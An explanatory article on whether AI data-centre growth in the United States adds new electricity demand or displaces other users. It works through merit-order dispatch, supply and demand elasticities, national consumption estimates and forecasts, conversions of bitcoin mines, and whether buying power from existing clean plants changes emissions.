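# Does AI data-centre growth add electricity demand or reallocate existing generation?

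## What does it mean for a data centre to add demand or to displace other users?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have run data centres for decades to host websites and store files, and the newest ones also train and run artificial intelligence models. In *AI for AI*, a modelling paper about the Texas grid, Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) report that most Texas sites, open or planned, would draw less than 500 megawatts, but at least one would draw more than 2,500. By their figures, US data centres used 76 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 (1.9% of the national total) and more than 200 million in 2025 (4.8%).

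A data centre's electricity can come from existing power stations running more, from new ones, or from other users consuming less. If generation rises, the data centre has added to the total electricity the country makes and uses. If other users cut back instead, the total stays the same and the data centre has displaced them. Most real cases are a mixture, and the proportions largely determine how much carbon dioxide the data centre causes and how it affects other users' prices. Most of the research concerns the United States, where some regions buy power through competitive wholesale markets and others rely on regulated monopolies, so its findings do not always apply to other countries.

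### Energy, capacity and balance

Energy is electricity delivered over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Capacity is the most that a plant or a wire can deliver at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW). A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876,000 MWh a year. Retail bills routinely fail to distinguish the two, as Knittel (2026) argues in *Smart Meters, Dumb Prices*. Two customers can use the same energy in a year and impose different costs, because the grid must keep more generating capacity ready for a customer whose use peaks when everyone else's does.

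Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match use at every moment. Operators monitor this balance through the frequency of the alternating current, which falls when use exceeds generation because the spinning generators slow down. In Britain, the rules require the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz, and the control room aims to keep it within 0.2, according to *What is frequency?* by NESO, the system operator. The same balance applies with batteries, which count as users while charging and as generators while discharging.

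### Which power station runs next

In a wholesale electricity market, price determines which plants run. ISO New England's *Who decides where New England's electricity comes from?* (2026) describes the process in the six-state region whose grid ISO New England operates. Power stations and importers offer a quantity of electricity and the lowest price they will accept, and some large customers offer to use less in return for payment. Software ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, known as the merit order, and accepts them in that order until there is enough to meet demand. Every accepted supplier receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer, and the process repeats every five minutes.

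The marginal generator is the power station that changes its output when demand changes slightly. It is usually the last one accepted to meet demand, so it also sets the wholesale price.

Running costs, mostly fuel, determine a plant's place in the merit order. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants cost very little to run and come first. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) calculated the cost of one more MWh at nearly 3,400 fuel-burning US generating units in 2025 in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Coal units averaged $31, gas units $47 and oil units $356. Gas units ranged from $14 to $558, so coal, gas and oil units are mixed together in real merit orders. The US has only about 12,000 MW of oil capacity, compared with about 440,000 MW of gas, so costs rise steeply over a small amount of capacity at the end of the merit order.

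A hypothetical grid illustrates how this affects a new load. The grid has four groups of plants with the Dallas paper's average costs. A 100 MW data centre connects either on a mild evening, when other users want 900 MW, or on a hot evening, when they want 1,080 MW.

| | Capacity (MW) | Running cost ($/MWh) | Mild evening, without → with data centre (MW) | Hot evening, without → with data centre (MW) |
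|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and wind | 400 | near 0 | 400 → 400 | 400 → 400 |
| Coal | 300 | 31 | 300 → 300 | 300 → 300 |
| Gas | 400 | 47 | 200 → 300 | 380 → 400 |
| Oil | 50 | 356 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 |
| Cuts by other users | | | 0 → 0 | 0 → 30 |

On the mild evening, gas is the marginal fuel, so gas plants generate another 100 MW for the data centre and the price stays at $47. The whole load is added demand. On the hot evening, the same data centre gets 20 MW from gas and 50 MW from oil before generating capacity runs out. Other users have to give up the remaining 30 MW, and the price rises to at least $356.

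Suppose such hot evenings fill 60 hours a year. The displaced energy is then 1,800 MWh, or 0.2% of the data centre's annual 876,000 MWh. Measured by annual energy, almost all of the load is additional, but in those 60 hours, when supply is scarce, nearly a third of it is met by taking supply from other users. Whether the data centre adds demand or displaces other users therefore needs separate answers for energy over the year and capacity at the peak.

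The merit order also explains why a grid's average emission rate, the carbon figure companies most often quote, can mislead. This rate is the grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. If a grid gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, its average rate is 0.2 tonnes per MWh. But if the gas plants supply all the extra power for a new data centre, each MWh it uses adds 0.4 tonnes, twice the average. On a grid that burns mostly coal but meets new demand with gas, the average rate can instead overstate the emissions a data centre adds.

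### The supply balance

Because generation and use always match, the electricity for a new load has to show up somewhere in this sum:

new load = extra output from existing plants + output from new plants + clean output that would have gone to waste + extra net imports − extra losses + reductions by other users

The wasted output is mostly wind and solar power. *Electric generator dispatch depends on system demand* (2012), an explainer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), notes that operators sometimes hold wind farms back to keep supply level with demand. A data centre that runs in those hours can use power that the farms would not otherwise have generated. Losses enter with a minus sign because wires turn some electricity into heat and lose more when they carry more, so plants have to produce slightly more than the data centre takes.

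In a hypothetical case, a data centre uses an extra 100 MWh. Existing gas plants generate 60 MWh more, a new solar farm supplies 20, wind turbines that would have stood idle supply 5, and a neighbouring grid supplies 10. Transmission and distribution losses reduce that 95 MWh to 90, and other users cut their consumption by the remaining 10. The data centre's load is therefore 90 per cent added demand and 10 per cent displacement.

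Whether a data centre adds demand or displaces other users depends on a comparison between the world with it and the world without it, not between this year and last year. A gas plant may burn less fuel this year than last because the winter was mild, and still burn more than it would have without the data centre. Kay and colleagues make this comparison for 2021 to 2025 by running an hourly model of the US generating fleet twice, first with data-centre use included and then with an estimate of it subtracted. Nobody can observe the world without the data centres, so the accuracy of such results depends on the model.

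Ten MWh of imported electricity also looks like an addition to the region that receives it, but the neighbouring region may have either generated more or supplied less to its own customers. Drawing the boundary around the whole interconnected grid removes this ambiguity, because net imports are then zero. Kay and colleagues instead hold flows between regions at their historical levels, so in their model the extra power always comes from plants in the data centre's own region. They acknowledge that in reality a neighbour with cheaper idle plants would supply part of it.

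Some new electricity use directly replaces old use. When a firm moves its computing to a data centre and switches off its own servers, its consumption falls, but not because electricity became more expensive. Net demand growth is the rise in total use, which equals the data centre's consumption minus both this replaced use and any displaced use.

### Two meanings of "reallocation"

People on both sides of the argument say that data centres "reallocate" electricity, and they mean two different things by it.

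A data centre displaces other users when they physically consume less electricity because it consumes more, as with the 30 MW on the hot evening. For example, a factory drops a shift or a household turns down its air conditioning.

A contract that reallocates existing generation changes which buyer gets credit for a plant's output without changing how much any plant generates. Suppose a technology company agrees to buy everything a thirty-year-old nuclear plant produces. US nuclear plants almost always run at full output, according to EIA, so the contract would not make this one produce more. The company can now call its supply nuclear, and the plant's previous customers no longer can. The data centre's 100 MW of demand still has to be met, most likely by a gas plant generating more. Electricity from different plants is indistinguishable once it reaches the grid, which ISO New England gives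 as a reason for paying every supplier the same price.

A data centre's clean-power contracts do not by themselves show whether it displaces other users. A data centre with no such contract may displace other users if the grid is short of power, while one that has bought a nuclear plant's output may displace nobody. Whether such a contract keeps a plant open or gets a new one built is a separate question, which depends on what would have happened without the buyer.

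### The share of a new load that is an addition

The split of a new load between extra generation and cuts in other users' consumption depends on how strongly suppliers and those users respond to price. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. Here e_s is the elasticity of supply, and e_d is the absolute value of the elasticity of other users' demand.

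Let total use before the data centre be Q, and let the new load equal a fraction x of Q. The price rises by some proportion p. Suppliers respond by producing e_s × p × Q more, and other users respond by consuming e_d × p × Q less. Together the two responses have to cover the new load:

e_s × p × Q + e_d × p × Q = x × Q

Dividing through by Q and solving for p gives the price rise:

p = x / (e_s + e_d)

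The extra output, e_s × p × Q, is then this fraction of the new load:

added share = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

The remainder, e_d / (e_s + e_d), is displacement. This is the standard result for any competitive market that gains a buyer willing to pay any price, and its best-known recent use concerns corn. The US government requires fuel companies to blend ethanol into petrol, and most American ethanol comes from corn. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) applied the same price formula to the world market for staple crops, where the ethanol rule amounted to a 5% shift in demand, and estimated that prices rose by about 30%. Supply was roughly twice as responsive as demand, so about two thirds of the crop that went into fuel was new production and about one third was food that people and animals no longer ate. Roberts and Schlenker published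 the underlying method in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (*American Economic Review*, 2013).

The same work describes a case similar to the firm with the basement servers. Ethanol plants leave a residue that farmers can feed to livestock. If a third of the calories are recovered this way, the shift in demand is a third smaller, and the price rise drops from 30% to 20%. Likewise, x for a data centre should be its load minus any load it replaces.

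For electricity, 0.1 is a reasonable round number for e_d over the short run. Kudela, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive*, pooled 4,720 estimates from 462 studies, using data from 1934 to 2024. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large and tidy effects, they estimate 0.16 within about a year. Among the best-designed studies, mainly randomised trials and natural experiments, the figure is 0.09. These are responses to the price on the customer's bill, though, and wholesale power is only part of the bill. Knittel finds that energy supply makes up 43% of one Massachusetts household's bill. If that is typical, a 10% rise in the wholesale price lifts the bill by about 4%, and the response to the wholesale price is less than half of what the studies report. So 0.1 may be somewhat high for the first year.

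Now take a load equal to 5% of existing demand. That is about what all US data centres together represented in 2025, as if the entire stock had arrived overnight. With e_d at 0.1, everything turns on e_s:

| Supply elasticity | Added | Displaced | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (plenty of idle plant) | 83% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.02 (almost every plant already running) | 17% | 83% | 42% |
| 0 (no spare output at all) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

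The US as a whole has probably been closer to the top row than the bottom, and perhaps above it. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres have raised US wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average. Data centres make up about 5% of demand, so this implies a supply elasticity very roughly between 0.8 and 2.5. The inference is crude because the data-centre load grew over the period and its true size is uncertain. The model also holds other users' consumption fixed, so it counts the whole load as an addition by construction. A model of this type therefore cannot be used as evidence that displacement is small.

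Both elasticities grow with time, as people replace appliances and buildings and developers build new plants. Kudela and colleagues put the long-run demand response at 0.38, more than double the short-run figure. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) distinguishes a hot day, which pushes operators up the existing merit order, from a lasting new load, which brings investment in new plants. The added share rises over time only if supply elasticity grows proportionally faster than demand elasticity. This is likely where developers can build freely, but not where something blocks them. If e_s stayed at 0.5 while e_d rose to 0.38, the added share would fall from 83% to 57%.

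Crosier and colleagues modelled the blocked case. In one run, they froze Texas supply while data-centre demand grew by 6,000 MW a year and other demand by 3% a year. Data centres crowded out traditional users, and the average wholesale price doubled from $30 to $60 per MWh over ten years. The price rose surprisingly slowly because they gave traditional customers a demand curve with an elasticity of 0.75 at the starting price, about twice the long-run figure from the meta-analysis and several times the short-run one. With less responsive customers, the price would rise much more steeply but displacement would be about the same, because when e_s is zero the whole load comes out of other people's use, whatever e_d is.

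### Where the formula stops working

The algebra treats both responses as straight lines, which is fine for small changes, but a 42% price rise is not small. If the elasticities are instead constant along the whole curve, the price rise becomes 53% in the middle row and 67% in the bottom row. The added share in the middle row is still about 17%, so the shares depend less on the shape of the curves than the prices do. A real merit order rises in uneven steps, as the invented grid showed, and e_s can fall from well above zero to nearly zero within one evening.

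Averaging over that variation before applying the formula also understates the price rise. If e_s is 0.5 in half the hours and 0.02 in the other half, the average price rise is 25%, but using the average elasticity of 0.26 in the formula gives 14%. Berry and colleagues met the same problem with uncertain elasticities. They drew a million pairs of values and averaged the resulting price rises, which gave a higher figure than the single best guess.

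A more serious difficulty is that most customers never see the price that is supposed to make them cut back. Utilities have traditionally charged households a flat rate. The Kleinman Center's *How Can We Improve the Efficiency of Electricity Pricing Systems?* notes that in extreme peak hours this rate is far below the wholesale price, so households have no financial reason to use less. The US energy regulator's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (FERC staff, 2025) reports 18.2 million customers on time-based rates in 2023, compared with 167.2 million meters nationwide, and that count includes plans that follow a timetable set months ahead. For the great majority of customers, e_d within the hour is close to zero. They respond later, if at all, when the higher cost reaches their bills. Their bills may not reflect the full increase, because retail rates also recover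 the fixed cost of plants and wires, and a large new customer can spread that cost over more MWh.

Some customers do respond within the hour because they are paid to, an arrangement called demand response. Programmes in the seven US wholesale markets could cover about 6.5% of peak demand in 2024. Markets such as New England's rank offers to use less electricity alongside offers to generate it, so part of what looks like a supply response can be a factory switching off. In the supply balance, the factory's cut belongs under reductions by other users, and e_s should count only generation.

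If too few customers face the price and the paid cuts run out, the operator has to balance the grid by disconnecting customers. Displacement is then a blackout, and who loses power depends on which circuits the operator cuts, not on who values electricity least. An incident near Baltimore on 11 August 2025 shows the order of events, although it followed the loss of a substation and not a shortage of power stations. Demand-response programmes cut demand by 230 MW and the operator lowered the voltage. By the operator's account, reported by FERC, those steps reduced a potential disconnection of 1,200 MW to one of 20 MW that lasted 28 minutes.

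## How much has data-centre growth raised total electricity use?

No US agency meters data centres as a group, so every national figure for their electricity use comes from a model. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses server and chip shipment records to estimate how many machines are still running. It multiplies that number by the power each type draws, then adds storage, networking and cooling. Its estimate for 2024 is 192 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million MWh), or 4.7% of US electricity use. It puts growth at 22% in 2025, which gives about 234 TWh, or roughly 5.6% of the total. Part of the 2025 figure is a projection, because the main shipment data stop after the third quarter of that year.

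The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded largely by utilities, bases its estimates on lists of data-centre projects instead. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives 177 to 192 TWh for 2024, so the two methods give fairly similar results for the recent past.

Worldwide, the share is much smaller. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. That is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world consumption reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that data centres added about 70 TWh in 2025, while total use rose by around 800 TWh. China accounted for 58% of that total rise.

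The same IEA analysis attributes about half of US growth in 2025 to data centres. US consumption rose by about 2% (some 85 TWh), and in the Berkeley model, data centres added 42 TWh, also about half. This agreement provides limited support for the estimate because Smith and colleagues describe IEA's forecasting method as broadly consistent with their own. The share also varies with the weather. In 2024, a hot summer helped push total growth to 2.8% (about 110 TWh), and data centres accounted for only about a fifth of it.

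Virginia's utilities sold nearly 30 TWh more electricity to commercial customers in 2025 than in 2019, according to EIA data reported in CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026). These are billed sales rather than modelled estimates, but electric vehicles and electric heating account for some of the increase. EPRI estimates that data centres now use more than a quarter of the state's electricity.

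### Why computing once grew without using more electricity

Total US electricity use grew by less than 0.7% a year over the decade to 2024, while computing expanded greatly. EPRI's *Powering Data Centers* (2024) describes data-centre load as roughly flat for almost a decade. It cites IEA figures showing that, globally, the work done in data centres rose by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their electricity use rose by only 20 to 70%. The energy needed for each unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73%.

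Part of this came from better chips, and much of the rest from moving work out of company server rooms and into large cloud sites. The move saves energy because servers draw power even when idle. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle conventional server draws about 30% of its maximum. On a simplified version of their formula, a server that is busy 10% of the time draws an average of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37% of its maximum, and one that is busy 50% of the time draws 65%. Moving the work of five servers that are busy 10% of the time onto one that is busy 50% of the time therefore cuts electricity use by about two thirds.

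Cooling improved as well. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The US average fell from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, and sites for AI equipment are at about 1.15. The ratio cannot go below 1, so AI sites can cut their electricity use by at most another 13% this way. A company can likewise empty its office server room only once.

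AI seems to be only part of the reason the flat period ended, though it gets most of the blame. EPRI estimates that data centres' share of US electricity demand doubled from about 2% in 2017 to 4% in 2023, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. EPRI also estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of data-centre electricity. Applied to 192 TWh, that is 29 to 48 TWh, while data-centre use rose by 116 TWh between 2018 and 2024. Ordinary computing had already begun to grow faster than its efficiency gains could offset, and Smith and colleagues attribute the growth to both AI and conventional servers.

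AI matters far more to future growth in electricity use than to past growth. Energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year. However, video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all data-centre electricity by 2030, excluding the electricity needed to cool them.

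### What the new load replaced

Some of this load replaced other electricity use, most clearly at bitcoin mines. These are warehouses of specialised machines that compete to guess a number and earn bitcoin when they succeed. They already have the large grid connections that AI companies want. Core Scientific, a Texas-based miner, says it had switched on about 350 MW for the AI cloud company CoreWeave by early 2026 and expected to reach 590 MW a year later. It mined 45% less bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to its release on Business Wire. Keel Infrastructure has shut down all its US mining to prepare for data centres.

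TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) reports that the combined hashrate (guesses per second) of the listed miners it follows fell from 368 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in late 2025 to 319 in the second quarter of 2026. The article does not convert this into electricity. If the retired machines used 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible range for equipment a few years old, the drop would free 1 to 1.5 GW, or 9 to 13 TWh over a full year.

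That figure probably overstates how much AI replaced. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) concludes that much of the power, though not all, was going to AI conversions. Some of the machines were outside the United States. Mining had also become less profitable, so some machines would have shut down anyway, and those shutdowns don't offset AI's demand.

There is a ceiling, too. Morgan Stanley counted 6.3 GW of large operating mining sites, according to CARNM's *data center developers are zeroing in on a new target*. Running flat out, these would use 55 TWh a year. The Berkeley model has US data centres adding about 415 TWh between 2025 and 2030, so converting every one of those sites would offset 13% of the growth at most. (Another 2.5 GW was under construction, but a mine that has never run has no consumption to replace.)

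Data-centre statistics differ on whether a cryptocurrency mine converted to AI use counts as growth. Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mines, so a conversion appears in their series as entirely new load. EPRI counts mines as data centres, so the same conversion changes its total very little.

A data centre built on the site of a closed factory can still add to electricity demand. In Hawesville, Kentucky, the mining company TeraWulf is building one on the site of an aluminium smelter that Century Aluminum shut in 2022. TeraWulf will reuse the smelter's transmission lines and has leased the site to the AI company Anthropic for 20 years, according to *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, a filing with the state's utility regulator. The smelter had been closed for years before the lease, and nothing suggests it would otherwise have reopened. All of the data centre's consumption is therefore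 new compared with what would have happened without it, even though local electricity use may be close to its 2021 level. Reusing the transmission lines saved TeraWulf the time and money needed to build a connection.

The Berkeley model removes servers as they retire, including those in company server rooms, so its national totals already account for work that moved off them and need no further subtraction. AI servers have not displaced conventional ones. The US had 16.3 million servers in 2018, nearly all conventional, and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI chips. Smith and colleagues expect the number of conventional servers to keep growing to 2030.

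### From announced gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use in 2030 vary far more than estimates of current use. Smith and colleagues' central forecast is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. EPRI's range is 380 to 790 TWh, or 9 to 17%. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* notes that the gap between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts exceeds the current demand of California and Florida combined.

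Much of the spread between forecasts comes from what each one counts. Berkeley starts from expected chip shipments and estimates how heavily the machines will be used. Raising the assumed idle power and use of servers that answer users' requests, each from 20% to 30%, adds 133 TWh to its 2030 forecast. EPRI starts from construction projects and estimates how many will open. Its low case includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

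Requests to connect to the grid are an even worse guide, and Rhodium Group notes that forecasts based on them are too high. A developer who wants one site can apply to several utilities and build with whichever answers first, so each utility counts the same project. Some projects never find a tenant or funding. In an EPRI survey, about half of utilities had data-centre requests exceeding 50% of their current peak demand.

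Even the data centres that open draw less than their connections allow. Developers order large connections at the start, fill the buildings with servers over several years, and keep spare capacity in case equipment fails. Smith and colleagues estimate average use at around 50% of connection capacity, but note that good data are scarce. The example below starts with 10 GW of announced projects in one region. The first two deductions are invented for illustration, and the third uses the Berkeley figure.

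| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Announced | 10 GW |
| Remove the same projects filed with other utilities (3 GW) | 7 GW |
| Remove projects cancelled or delayed past the forecast year (2 GW) | 5 GW |
| Average draw at 50% of connection capacity | 2.5 GW |
| Multiply by 8,760 hours | 21.9 TWh a year |

Data centres with 5 GW of grid connections would consume 21.9 TWh a year if they used 50% of that capacity on average. Multiplying the announced 10 GW by 8,760 hours gives 87.6 TWh, four times as much. Data-centre companies are working to use more of each connection, so the 50% could change. At 70%, the same 5 GW would consume 30.7 TWh.

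Utility sales understate data-centre consumption when sites generate their own power, because that electricity never passes through a utility's meter. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plant by 2030, mostly in the United States. It finds that such sites need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than demand, so the plants might serve 9 to 21 GW of load. At a steady draw, that load would use roughly 80 to 180 TWh a year. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. Chip-based forecasts include this consumption wherever the power comes from, which is one reason they can exceed forecasts of utility sales.

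The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The Berkeley model adds 415 TWh of data-centre demand between 2025 and 2030, while IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US use will grow by 420 TWh over the next five years. If both were right, all other US consumption would barely grow. Smith and colleagues instead compare their figure with forecasts collected by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and find that data centres make up a third of growth. This share assumes the corporation's forecasts contain the same data-centre load as theirs. If utilities have included inflated connection requests in those forecasts, some of the growth attributed to other uses comes from data centres that may never be built.

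EIA is much more cautious over the long run. Its *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers alone will use 446 TWh in 2050 in the lowest case, while the Berkeley central case has them using about 425 TWh in 2030. Near-term forecasts have also changed. In January, EIA (2026) expected total US electricity use to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027. By October it expected 2.2% and 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

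### The net addition at the meter

US data centres used 42 TWh more electricity in 2025, and probably about nine tenths of that was a net addition to demand. The capacity that Core Scientific converted from mining could account for about 3 TWh of the growth, even at full power all year. Other conversions would add to that, but the large fall in mining came later. The Berkeley model projects that data centres will add another 68 TWh in 2026. Subtracting the full 9 to 13 TWh of lost mining leaves 81 to 87% of that growth as a net addition, and the true share is likely higher for the reasons above.

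Subtracting data-centre growth from total growth does not show whether some customers cut back because of higher prices. Consumption outside data centres still rose by about 43 TWh in 2025, so there is no sign in the national totals that data centres crowded out other users on a large scale. Some crowding out is still possible, because a cold winter raised heating demand and the rest of the country might have used more if power had been cheaper.

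The direction of the effect is therefore firm and the share fairly firm, at least for the United States. The size of the data-centre load is less certain because estimates depend on shipment records and assumptions about how busy servers are. To collect actual figures, EIA (2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys in March of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking each for data on at least one site. It plans a mandatory national survey afterwards, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Its last similar attempt, a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, stopped after two mining companies sued, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

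## Does buying power from an existing clean plant make a data centre's supply clean?

Companies that run large data centres buy a great deal of clean electricity, or at least the right to say that they use it. Some sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. Others buy renewable energy certificates, each a claim to one MWh of renewable generation that the plant's owner can sell apart from the electricity. Either way, the company can then report little or no carbon dioxide from that electricity. According to the fungibility argument, such a purchase leaves the grid's emissions unchanged if the plant already existed and would have run anyway. (Fungible goods are interchangeable, like the money in a bank account.)

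### The argument in steps

1. Nobody can trace a MWh on a shared grid from a plant to a buyer.
2. Existing wind, solar and nuclear plants come first in the merit order, so they already run whenever they can.
3. The extra electricity for a data centre therefore comes from whatever else can respond, usually a gas or coal plant.
4. A contract with an existing clean plant changes none of this and only moves the credit for the plant's output to a new buyer.

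On a hypothetical grid, customers use 2,000 MW. Nuclear and wind plants supply 1,500 MW, and gas plants supply the other 500 MW, emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. A 300 MW data centre then connects, either with no contract or with a contract for 300 MW of the nuclear plant's output.

| | Before the data centre | Data centre, no contract | Data centre, nuclear contract |
|---|---|---|---|
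| Nuclear and wind output (MW) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Gas output (MW) | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Grid emissions (tonnes an hour) | 200 | 320 | 320 |
| Attributed to the data centre | – | 42 | 0 |
| Attributed to everyone else | 200 | 278 | 320 |

Emissions rise from 200 to 320 tonnes an hour with or without the contract. The data centre's own emissions are zero if it is assigned those of the plant it buys from. They are about 42 tonnes an hour if every customer is assigned the grid's average rate of 0.139 tonnes per MWh (320 tonnes divided by 2,300 MWh). If the data centre is assigned the increase it causes, they are 120 tonnes an hour. Only this last figure measures the carbon dioxide it adds to the atmosphere.

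The contract also raises the other customers' share of the emissions from 200 to 320 tonnes, even though they still use 2,000 MW, because the data centre has claimed 300 MW of the clean output. In practice, many of them will never hear about this. If their utility keeps using the average rate, their accounts will show 278 tonnes and the data centre's will show none, so 42 tonnes will go uncounted.

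### Contract reshuffling

Chen, Nematkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation*, prove a version of this for a whole electricity market and call the effect contract reshuffling. Suppose a data-centre company buys 10 MWh from a gas plant and a town buys 10 MWh from a wind farm, and they swap suppliers. Both buyers still receive 10 MWh and both plants still sell 10 MWh, so power flows, fuel costs and total emissions stay the same. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, though, 4 tonnes have moved from the company's accounts to the town's. In general, if two buyers swap ε MWh between a plant with emission rate e₁ and a dirtier one with rate e₂, the buyer who ends up with the cleaner plant sheds this much:

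change in attributed emissions = −ε × (e₂ − e₁)

The other buyer gains the same amount. ε can take any value up to the smaller of the two original purchases, so the same physical grid is consistent with infinitely many sets of contracts and carbon accounts. Chen and colleagues note that nobody can reassign a signed PPA like this. Buyers have this freedom when they sign, renew or renegotiate.

They then ran the model on a standard 24-bus test network, where a bus is a point at which plants, lines or customers connect. Ordinary customers on the network use 2,850 MW. The model adds a data-centre company whose computing work needs 285 MW. The company runs most of this work itself, but it can also rent space in three small data centres beside renewable plants with output going to waste. The wasted output is only 11 MWh in the hour they model, so the small sites also buy some ordinary power.

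Chen and colleagues compared telling a company the small sites' emissions after the work is done with telling it beforehand, so that it can choose accordingly. When the company cared mostly about emissions, early disclosure cut the emissions attributed to its work from 43.15 to 35.90 tonnes, or 17%. The whole grid's emissions fell from 1,362.76 to 1,361.50 tonnes, or less than 0.1%, so the reduction across the grid was about a sixth of the reduction in the company's accounts. When the company cared mostly about cost, early disclosure slightly reduced its attributed emissions, from 39.59 to 38.97 tonnes, but the grid's emissions rose by nearly 8 tonnes.

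The result changes when other buyers hold forward contracts, which commit them in advance to particular plants. Chen and colleagues required ordinary customers to keep at least a set share of the purchases they would have made without the data centres. Shares of 60 to 80% had little effect. At 90%, if the company put enough weight on emissions, the grid's total emissions were 2 to 5% below the worst case of 1,370 tonnes.

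Other customers' contracts matter because they reduce the amount of existing clean power the data centre can buy. In the 300 MW example, suppose other customers hold long contracts for 1,400 of the 1,500 clean MW. The data centre can then buy only 100 MW of existing clean output. For the other 200 MW, it must either accept gas or pay for clean generation that would not otherwise happen. The test network includes a few low-emission plants that are expensive to run and probably sit idle much of the time, so a company willing to pay could get more out of them. On a real grid where nuclear, wind and solar plants already produce all they can, the company would have to get new clean generation built.

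The percentages come from one modelled hour on a small network, so they illustrate a mechanism and should not be applied to Virginia or Texas. The condition that limits reshuffling also looks hard to meet. Most households and businesses have no contract with a particular plant and get whatever mix is left over, and nothing stops a large buyer from contracting for the clean part of that mix.

### When a clean purchase does change emissions

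Each step of the argument can fail in some places. In *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand*, Dunkle Werner and Levinson (2025) sort the possibilities into four supply cases, each describing one place in one hour.

Usually, as in the example, every clean plant is running and fossil plants supply the rest. In that case, using electricity that carries a clean credit causes the same emissions as using electricity that doesn't.

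In their curtailment case, a new load causes no emissions because it uses clean power that would otherwise have been wasted. If the wind farms in the example had been holding back 100 MW, gas output would have risen by 200 MW instead of 300, and emissions by 80 tonnes an hour instead of 120. The data centre gets this benefit with or without a contract, as long as it draws power where and when clean power is being curtailed. Such hours are still scarce. In the projection that Dunkle Werner and Levinson use, coal and gas plants meet extra demand in 90% of hours across 133 areas of the United States in 2025, so a data centre that runs around the clock will usually increase fossil generation.

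The third case concerns location. The marginal generator is dirtier in some places than others, partly because of congested transmission lines. When a line is full, plants at the receiving end have to meet any extra demand there, even if the buyer has a contract with a wind farm at the other end. A data centre on the wind farm's side may well run on wind. With the set of power stations fixed, projected emissions from one more MWh in 2030 range from 418 kg in Texas to 681 kg in Arizona and New Mexico. If a crediting rule steered data centres from Arizona to Texas, emissions per extra MWh would fall by more than a third, but would still be about the same as from a gas plant.

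In the fourth case, buyers want more clean credits than the qualifying plants can supply. Some of them may use less electricity instead, which cuts emissions for reasons that have little to do with clean power. Dunkle Werner and Levinson remark that a rule crediting only electricity bought on Tuesdays would cut emissions in the same way. Otherwise the price of credits rises until developers find it worthwhile to build more clean plants than they had planned. This is the only way that buying credits creates clean electricity, so the effect of buying them depends heavily on how close the market is to a shortage.

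If any clean plant counts, the United States has more than enough clean power for its data centres. The projection puts zero-carbon generation at 2,950 TWh in 2030, or 63% of the national total. The Berkeley laboratory's central forecast has data centres using 649 TWh that year. All of them could claim to run entirely on clean power, with more than three quarters of the clean output left over. State laws also require utilities to buy some renewable power, but national production already far exceeds those requirements.

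A surplus like that keeps certificates too cheap to get much built. In a made-up example, a wind developer needs $45 per MWh to go ahead and can sell the electricity for $40. The project gets built if certificates sell for $5 per MWh, but not if they sell for $2. Owners of plants that are already running have no costs left to recover from certificates, so they will sell them at almost any price, and new demand has to absorb all of those certificates before the price reaches $5.

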